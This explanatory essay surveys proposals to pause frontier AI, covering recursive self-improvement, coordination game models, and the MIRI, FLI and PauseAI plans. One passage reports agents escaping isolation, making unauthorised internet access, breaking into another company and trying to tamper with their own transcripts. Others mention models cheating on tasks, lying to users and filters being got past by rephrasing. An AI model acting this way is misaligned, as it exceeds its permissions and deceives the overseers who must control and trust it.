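# Pausing frontier AI: the proposals, the arguments, and their place among AI safety strategies

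## Technical work, governance and coordination in AI safety

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Some people in the field do engineering on the models, some draft rules for the companies that build them, and some look for ways to get rival companies and countries to hold back together. Proposals to pause frontier AI, which would stop a defined part of its development for a time, belong mainly with this last kind of work. What a pause would stop depends on how developers make the models.

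### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides the development of an AI model into stages. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other data. In pretraining, they train a neural network on billions or trillions of these examples; a language model learns mostly by predicting the next fragment of a text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines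 the base model for use, through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training algorithm rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. The reward may depend on which answers people prefer or on an automated check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Finally, developers connect the model to tools like a web browser or a code editor, which makes it an agent that can carry out a long task with little help.

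AI progress depends on data, algorithms and compute (the computing power used to train or run a model). Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. So a fixed cap on training compute would still allow more capable models each year.

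According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from making models bigger. "Frontier training" therefore has to cover all the computation that produces a new frontier model, including reinforcement learning after the first large run.

### Recursive self-improvement

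AI systems now do a good deal of this work. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out the step that Good left implicit, in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.

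Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which the company said had not happened yet. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to any process in which AI helps advance AI research, whether through better code and designs, better data or many systems dividing the labour. The broader definition is more useful for thinking about a pause, because the process has no clear starting moment.

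It is well under way in that looser sense. Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. People still chose most of the goals. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a later Anthropic figure. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did by itself, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

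Would such a loop speed up by itself, with no extra researchers and no extra training compute? Cunningham and colleagues give a condition. Call *a* the percentage by which the flow of new algorithmic improvements changes when algorithms are already 1% more efficient, holding AI capability fixed. Call *b* the percentage rise in that flow when AI capability rises by 1%, and *c* the percentage rise in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient. The loop accelerates by itself if

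*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1.

Below 1, growth slows, because good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, so the outcome depends on how much AI helps research multiplied by how much research helps AI. By a rough calculation, a one-point gain on a standard capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The economists estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

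Chan and colleagues look further ahead, to when AI does all the research. They draw on estimates that a similar ratio would then lie between 1.2 and 1.9, again with 1 as the threshold. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, progress would run ten times faster within about a year and a half. The two results are compatible, since the lower one describes a loop that still includes people. Progress could be slower, though, because experiments need compute, training runs can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. The evidence on how much each factor matters is thin.

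### What safety work is meant to prevent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with making biological or chemical weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Systemic risks come from wide use of AI across society. The clearest example is disruption of the labour market.

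The most serious of the malfunctions is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Much technical research is on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The report, published in February 2026, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The worry has since become less abstract. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which roughly 1,200 of the company's internal agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident was a failure of containment at a leading developer, though not loss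 of control in the full sense.

Recursive self-improvement would bring all of these dangers forward and leave less time to prepare. It would also remove people from the process, so they would lose the chance to notice a misaligned system corrupting its successor's training. Chan and colleagues add the political danger that a company or state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that the usual checks on power would stop working.

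### Three kinds of work

One way to sort the work against these dangers is to ask what it changes.

Technical work makes AI systems safer by changing them or improving people's understanding of them. One example is research on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may soon have to oversee systems more capable than themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic gave this problem to two human researchers and a group of Claude agents. Both groups tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, though their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Another example is filters that block harmful requests and answers. These have improved, but users can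 still sometimes get past them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

Governance changes the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that a developer works under. A government could require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI. Chan and colleagues recommend this because companies use their newest systems internally first, and outsiders may see none of this use. A government could also place independent auditors inside a company, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

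Through coordination, several actors agree to restrain themselves together when none wants to do so alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training. Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* suggests a "grand bargain", a treaty in which countries would promise not to rush ahead of one another in exchange for a share of AI's benefits.

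This working division is not standard. Other writers divide the field differently, and a pause falls into a different category in each scheme.

### Other ways to divide the field

In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre in Oxford, Allan Dafoe defines AI governance broadly, as the question of how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI. This includes managing competition between developers, and Dafoe counts international control of AI among the most important problems in the field. On this view, a pause is part of governance. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* also treats pauses as part of governance, listing temporary and permanent ones alongside licensing, safety practices inside laboratories, and treaties.

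Dafoe also gives a good reason to treat coordination separately. Some risks are "structural", meaning that harm arises even though nobody in particular is careless or malicious, as when the combustion engine led to urban sprawl and climate change. In such cases it is hard to identify one actor who could have prevented the harm by behaving better. If competition pushes every developer to cut corners, a rule that binds only one of them does little. The kinds of work still affect one another. Less competition reduces the demands on technical safety research, and technical advances in verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement, can make the agreement possible.

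In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts safety work by function. The aim is to keep the most powerful AI that a developer has built within the limit of what it could build safely. Safety progress raises that limit, risk evaluation tracks both levels, and capability restraint holds development back when it would exceed the limit. A global pause is one form of restraint. Carlsmith also calls it a waystation, a milestone that should make the remaining steps easier, although somebody still has to plan those steps.

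For the study of pauses, this is probably the strongest alternative to the three-way division. It has a category, "restraint", that covers pauses, and a separate one for risk evaluation. The three-way division splits evaluation between technical work, which includes designing a test for dangerous capabilities, and governance, which includes requiring a company to run it. But "restraint" covers one company's caution, a national limit on compute and a pact between states, which differ greatly in how many parties have to agree. Carlsmith's later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, addresses this by separating individual from collective restraint.

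BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, published a list of strategies compiled by someone who had read more than 50 plans. The list first divides the strategies into international and domestic ones. Pause proposals are international and fall under "cooperative international deterrence", in which everyone agrees not to build dangerous AI and then enforces the agreement. The international strategies also include a nearly opposite plan, in which a coalition of well-meaning states builds advanced AI before anyone else does. Domestic strategies include a race by trusted companies or governments, and efforts to make society more resilient.

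Another familiar comparison covers three grand strategies. Cooperative development uses national and international rules to help trustworthy developers and defensive technologies stay ahead. Strategic advantage means that the United States, and perhaps its allies, race to build advanced AI first. A global moratorium slows or stops development above a certain level of capability to gain time. In this comparison a pause is a whole strategy, and the case for it grows as alignment looks harder and the time left seems shorter. BlueDot Impact's list puts the moratorium under cooperative deterrence, strategic advantage under domestic racing, and cooperative development under resilience. *AI governance to avoid extinction*, also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four scenarios, one of which is a coordinated global halt.

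Unlike schemes of this last type, which classify possible futures, the three-way division classifies kinds of work. Someone who wants a moratorium still needs people to do all three kinds.

### Borderline cases

A national licensing law that bars companies from training models above a certain level without a permit is a form of governance, because each company must obey it regardless of what its rivals prefer. The law does not bind developers abroad, but it slows every company in the country at once, which solves a coordination problem among them. Carlsmith therefore counts domestic regulation as collective restraint, and is more hopeful about it than about restraint between countries, which have no government above them.

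A treaty is a form of coordination, because each state accepts limits in return for limits on the others. States also need governance, through domestic laws, to carry it out, and technical work to develop ways to detect cheating.

If a company sets its own safety threshold and promises to stop when a model crosses it, that is a company rule, and so governance, as long as the company would stop even if its competitors did not. If the promise depends on competitors stopping too, it is an offer of coordination. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage safety risks. Carlsmith describes two ways a company can act alone. A leading company can "burn" its lead by spending the extra time on safety, or a company can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind.

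A chip that reports its own use is the hardest case to classify. Designing it is engineering, but the chip doesn't change the AI model. It is best thought of as a verification tool, which serves governance if its reports go to a national regulator and coordination if they go to the other parties to a treaty. BlueDot Impact classifies it under coordination.

### Four questions that define a pause

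People use the word "pause" for plans that have little in common. A clear plan specifies what stops, who stops, what triggers the stop, and what ends it. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a scheme for frontier developers, specifies all four. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain research and development activities, and other developers stop related work. Work resumes only when developers reach certain safety thresholds.

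The most obvious target for a pause is large pretraining runs, but so much progress now comes from reinforcement learning and other later steps that banning only those runs would let much of frontier development continue. A broader pause could cover research that makes training more efficient, or the use of AI to do AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare options to pause specific data-centre workloads that use AI for AI research. A narrower pause could cover only autonomous general-purpose agents and leave out tools for particular tasks. None of these pauses would require withdrawing existing models.

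The kind of work a pause requires depends largely on who stops. A single company can stop by its own decision, and a country can stop all of its companies by law, but a pause across a coalition of states or the whole world takes coordination.

Proposals for a pause differ in what would trigger it. Some plans would begin at once or on a fixed date. Others wait for a sign of danger, such as a failed test or a "red line", a type of behaviour that the parties have agreed in advance must set off a response. Todd would time a slowdown for when AI starts to speed up AI research, arguing that an extra year would be most valuable then. A plan that waits for a sign needs someone to watch for it, with access to what happens inside the companies.

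Proposals to restrain AI development differ in what ends the restraint. A pause may end on a set date or when developers meet a stated standard. If there is no date and only a stated condition can lift it, it is better called a halt. Under pacing, capabilities keep growing, but deliberately more slowly. Carlsmith observes that the most extreme proposals deal only with "red-lighting", the power to forbid, and leave open who would later give the green light and on what evidence. He prefers a series of gates, where developers must meet a safety standard before each new level of capability and the restraint stays in force after each gate.

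## Why a pause depends on coordination

Any developer can stop its own training, but getting its rivals to stop too is hard. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace complains that people who worry about AI tend to dismiss slowing it down because that would mean coordinating too many people. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show how hard the coordination is and what would make it easier.

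### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or to race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and neither gains on the other. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If either races, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe that lowers each developer's payoff by 10. The numbers are invented for illustration.

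| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1 − 10*p*, B: 4 − 10*p* |
| **A races** | A: 4 − 10*p*, B: 1 − 10*p* | A: 2 − 10*p*, B: 2 − 10*p* |

If A expects B to race, the risk of catastrophe is the same whatever A does, so A races and gets 2 instead of 1. If A expects B to pause, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 − 10*p* by racing. A then does better by racing if *p* is below 0.1 and by pausing if *p* is above 0.1.

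So when *p* is below 0.1, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 2 − 10*p* each, which is less than the 3 each would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will pause still gains by racing.

Above 0.1, a developer's best reply to a rival that pauses is to pause too, though its best reply to a rival that races is still to race. The game now has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Both developers prefer the outcome where both pause, but a developer that expects its rival to race has good reason to race as well.

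Carlsmith argues that AI development may well be a stag hunt. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if your competitor does, and 10% if neither side rushes. If the competitor rushes, you do better by building superintelligence first. If the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and the extra power may not be worth that.

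### How confident a developer must be

Let *q* be the probability, in one developer's judgment, that the other will pause. Racing gains it one point either way (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Racing adds to the danger only if the other developer pauses, since otherwise the danger is there already. The expected cost of that added danger is 10*p* × *q*. So the developer should pause only if 10*pq* is greater than 1, or

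*q* > 1/(10*p*).

At *p* = 0.2, a developer should pause only if it is more than 50% confident that the other developer will too. At *p* = 0.5, that threshold falls to 20%.

Disagreement about risk therefore changes which game the developers are playing. Suppose A thinks *p* is 0.5 and B thinks it is 0.05. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, A will race too, even though it believes there is an even chance of catastrophe. Convincing B that *p* is 0.2 would make a joint pause possible, but B would still race unless it thought A more likely than not to pause.

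Credible assurance can matter as much as persuasion. A developer with *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.4 will race. It would pause if an argument convinced it that *p* was above 0.25, or if evidence about its rival raised *q* above 0.5. If the developer already takes the risk seriously, evidence about its rival may be easier to supply than another argument about the danger. This fits an older finding. Dasdan (2026) reports in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed experiments and concluded that people cooperate more when they understand the dilemma and have reason to believe others will not defect.

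Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the same logic to states. They call a race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" because racing risks war, loss of control and the collapse of checks on power at home. In their illustrative payoffs, read as their argument requires, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine. They conclude that verification could make cooperation possible even if it were far from perfect.

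That follows from their payoffs, but the payoffs assume that both governments see the danger in roughly this way. Carlsmith points out that some actors may not believe in the risk, and would prefer a world where everyone races to one where everyone slows down. In the two-developer game, they would value racing together at more than 3, so they would have no reason to sign an agreement to slow down, even one that was sure to hold.

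### What the game leaves out

In the game, one racer is as dangerous as two. If a second racer instead raised the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1, pausing would be the better choice even when the other side races. Carlsmith mentions that a second racer could add risk, because one developer's attempt at alignment could fail where another's succeeds.

It also makes second place a bad outcome. A developer that stays behind may be able to copy the leader or learn from its mistakes. If that raised its payoff from 1 to more than 2, pausing would again be the better reply to a rival that races.

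Real races have more than two competitors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models AI labs that compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of catastrophe. With three labs, each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but keeps all the benefit of arriving sooner. In the main scenario, two labs would each put 11% of their compute into making models more capable, three would put in 50%, and four would put in 95%, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four. These figures depend on an assumed 75% risk at full speed, which Gan took from another group's scenario, so the direction of the trend is more informative than the exact numbers.

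One competitor may also be ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a trailing one, where a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. "Pausing" here means taking every precaution, and a state that pauses can still win, so it is closer to pacing than to a full stop. In the paper's winner-takes-all case, with little uncertainty about who would win, the formulas imply that two level states each do best to pause if the other pauses, once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the leader instead has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause even against a racer once the harm exceeds about 1.4 times that value, but the trailing state will race against a paused leader until the harm reaches about 3.6 times. Between those two thresholds, the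 leader pauses and the trailing state tries to overtake it.

Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent did. The evidence is weak because the analysis was exploratory and the risk fell only on the player who took it.

Finally, developers can change their speed over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time and watch each other's progress. In the model, safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. In a middle range, both are equilibria. When the danger is high,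 constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, the firms can hold each other to a safe pace if each threatens to race forever after any breach. The threat works if both firms would earn more from keeping to the safe pace forever than from racing forever, and if each can detect a breach soon enough. A firm that can build more capable models internally and deploy them only later can gain a large lead before its rival responds. Repeated play can therefore make restraint possible without a treaty, but not between firms that think the danger is small.

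### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early AI race model that later work still draws on. Teams in the model choose how careful to be, rather than whether to pause or race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

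A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward that rival. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team gains by neglecting safety.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team at equilibrium chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Adding teams makes each one less careful. A team bears the extra risk of its own carelessness only if it wins, which happens less often with more rivals, while its chance of overtaking the others by being slightly less careful does not shrink in the same way.

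The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, because it knows that being careful could lose it the lead.

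However, adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. Public knowledge of capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge if skill and enmity both matter little. Having teams know no one's capability, including their own, is never riskier than public or private knowledge.

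This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. But the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and have no agreement to monitor, so they learn only how close the race is when they find out about a rival's capabilities. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, so they can also use this information to detect a breach. An agreement would therefore work best if it revealed whether each side is complying, but as little as possible about each side's progress.

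Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and sharing technology, all of which reduce the number of rivals or the enmity between them. Their model probably understates the case for restraint, because it assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption, which allows for a stable pause between evenly matched states.

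### What governance and technical work supply

Governance can make a promise to pause binding by changing the payoffs. Suppose a regulator in the two-developer game imposes a penalty of *f* on racing. Racing now gains a developer 1 − *f* before counting the risk of catastrophe, so it should pause if 10*pq* > 1 − *f*. If the penalty is greater than 1, pausing is better even for a developer that sees no danger and expects its rival to race. Markets can sometimes reduce the gain from racing too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) notes that consumers often pay less for unsafe products, which makes cutting corners less profitable.

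Penalties are harder to arrange between states. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh the stakes when a government thinks its survival is in question. They put more weight on verification. It raises *q* without changing the payoffs, because each side knows the other would see a breach and respond.

Making a promise checkable is largely technical work. Inspectors need tools that can show whether a data centre is doing forbidden training but don't expose military or commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research that attributes the rarity of arms control treaties to this trade-off, because enough access to satisfy the other side can threaten the security of the state under inspection. They think a treaty limited to superintelligence would be easier to check than one on AI in general, as long as building superintelligence takes very large, recognisable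 data centres.

Technical work is also needed to determine when to resume. The halt proposed in *AI governance to avoid extinction* would last until the field had "justified confidence" that progress could continue without catastrophic risk, which might take decades of research. Rivals would have to agree on what counts as enough evidence. If only one side thinks the standard has been met, each will again have to guess whether the other is about to race.

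### Is a pause simply governance?

A pause would consist of laws, treaties and inspections, so it is reasonable to ask why it should be a separate category from AI governance. *AI governance to avoid extinction* classifies a halt as governance in its title, which is correct under the broad definition in Dafoe's essay for the Future of Humanity Institute.

Separating coordination from governance matters in practice because a law that imposes a pause in one country coordinates only the developers there. That country still has to deal with other countries, and its law neither changes what they gain by racing nor shows what they will do. If every frontier developer were in the same country, a domestic law would be enough, and a pause could be classed as governance. As long as the United States and China both have leading developers, a pause also requires coordination between countries. Carlsmith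 adds that creating an international body with the powers of a national government might be a bad idea, because it would concentrate so much power.

Governance can also make developers safer without slowing them down. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan's model suggests that rules of this kind would reduce risk much more if all the labs also slowed down together. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs would race harder in response, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on capability research, it would fall to 4%.

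### What one developer can do alone

In the two-developer game, a developer that pauses while the other races loses a point and leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged. Anthropic used much the same reasoning about itself in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, released in February 2026. It warned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some of these recommendations used to be unilateral commitments. Others are still unilateral commitments, including protections for models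 that reach the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

The argument is serious, but it also suits a company that wants to keep building. It is strongest if rivals would not slow down at all and the company's own work adds little to the danger, and neither is certain.

In Gan's main scenario, when one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. But if the prize for winning were smaller compared with what the labs already stand to keep, a modest slowdown by one lab would lead the others to speed up.

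A developer that pauses alone does not stop the others. If a leading developer pauses to work on safety, it can stop only for as long as its lead lasts. A developer that drops out of the race altogether can keep doing and publishing safety research. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sees other reasons to drop out. A developer might think it wrong to risk destroying humanity even if someone else will take the same risk, or it might hope to reduce the pressure on others a little.

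A pause can also show rivals that a developer is willing to hold back. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down when its rival never will loses only about 1.5% of its expected payoff. If the rival is willing to match it, the same slowdown leads both firms to a permanently safe pace. In the two-developer game, a rival with *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.4 would pause too if a visible pause raised its *q* above 0.5, but a rival that put *p* below 0.1 would take the lead. A developer that doesn't know which kind of rival it has can promise to stop if the other stops too. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a promise is enough in a trust dilemma, provided the other side believes it.

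## The case for stopping until safety is shown

The more likely a developer thinks a catastrophe is, the more readily it should pause. Some people think frontier development should stop everywhere, either because they think a catastrophe is very likely or because they find even a one-in-ten chance of one unacceptable. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They want a halt with no set end date, lifted only once someone has shown how to do the work safely.

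### The argument and its critics

The fullest version of the case comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. One of the institute's founders, Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, had already made the case more bluntly in TIME magazine. The argument has six premises:

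1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and could succeed within years.
2. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and researchers are not on course to find out in time.
3. An unsafe superintelligence would probably kill everyone or take control for good, so nobody would get a second try.
4. Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous system.
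5. Anyone who wants to build something that could kill everyone must first show that it is safe.
6. A worldwide halt is achievable and would do less harm than the danger it removes.

The conclusion is that every country should stop development towards superintelligence until someone has shown how to do it safely.

Several leading companies say they want to build superintelligence, but how soon they could do it is less certain. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033. Progress could become very fast after that. Someone who expects superintelligence to take many decades could accept the rest of the argument and still see no urgency.

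The claim that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe starts from how developers train models. A training algorithm sets the weights, so engineers can't write a goal into a model or read off the goals it has acquired. Developers also struggle with much easier problems: users still find ways around safeguards, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the field would have to close at once if it were held to the engineering standards for an ordinary road bridge.

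Many people in AI safety reject the strong form of this premise. They agree that alignment is unsolved but think a few extra years might be enough, especially if AI systems do much of the research. A commenter on *New report*, a forum post about the MIRI team's work, argued that extra time before superintelligence would substantially improve the odds. On this view, only someone who accepts "the very strong version" of the claim that current plans are doomed should insist on a very long halt.

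Scher and colleagues reply that the first AIs used for alignment research might be too weak to solve alignment, while stronger ones would be dangerous if they were misaligned themselves. Anthropic's experiment of April 2026, in which AI agents outdid two human researchers on a supervision problem, is some evidence against this view. But those agents had a score to improve and people could check the result, and nobody has such a score for the safety of a superintelligence.

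Yudkowsky argues in TIME that people usually learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure to align superintelligence, so alignment would have to work on the "first really critical try". Scher and colleagues write that a misaligned superintelligence might cause human extinction deliberately, to stop people from building a rival to it, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

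Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

If nobody can foresee what a training run will produce, waiting for a clear warning is risky. Scher and colleagues add a practical reason to stop early, which is that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. People who would pause only on set conditions disagree because they think tests can give enough notice if developers leave a safety margin.

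The premise about the burden of proof rests on a comparison between AI and other dangerous industries. A 10% chance of AI killing 8 billion people would amount to 800 million expected deaths. Nuclear regulators impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Still, whether a halt is justified depends on how much it would reduce the danger, as well as on how large the danger is, and any estimate of that reduction must allow for the chance that the halt breaks down. Critics also object that delay would itself harm people if advanced AI would have cured diseases sooner.

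The claim that a halt is achievable and worth its drawbacks is probably the most disputed. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaks of sensitive information. It would also give governments powers they could abuse. They think the present course is worse even in this respect, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first aligned superintelligence.

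### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The best-known early demand was much more modest. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

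During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a lot to achieve in six months. The standard is also stricter than the precedent in the letter's footnote, an OECD principle that AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

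By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk. The laboratories kept training.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research or on systems already in use. It also refers to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test from "more powerful", because better algorithms can make a smaller model more capable. Neither wording includes a numerical threshold.

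Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he did not sign the letter because he thought it was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from such runs.

This follows if a large training run is more likely to kill everyone than a confrontation over it is to cause a nuclear war. It looks reckless to someone who thinks the danger from AI is modest or very uncertain. One reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum treated the call for pre-emptive strikes as a warning about where naive utilitarian reasoning leads.

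Others tried to turn the demand into a policy. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, proposes a treaty for all UN member states and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. New models and large training runs would need the agency's approval. Developers could train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. The group counts a system as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (adjustable numbers), uses more than 10²⁵ operations in training, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

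PauseAI accepts that alignment may be impossible, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. It argues that even a safe superintelligence would need strong democratic control, because no single company or country should hold so much power. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* says that regulators could still approve certain training runs, in reply to the objection that safety researchers need new models to study.

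A limit tied to one model soon becomes outdated. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its team's treaty. By February 2025, PauseAI's opening demand no longer named GPT-4 and instead asked for a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025).

More recently, da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as "an instrument, not our end goal" in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They think a movement needs one simple demand, and politicians who privately agree will not act without visible public support. A treaty would also need agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a policy framework ready for use, and a movement able to take advantage of a crisis.

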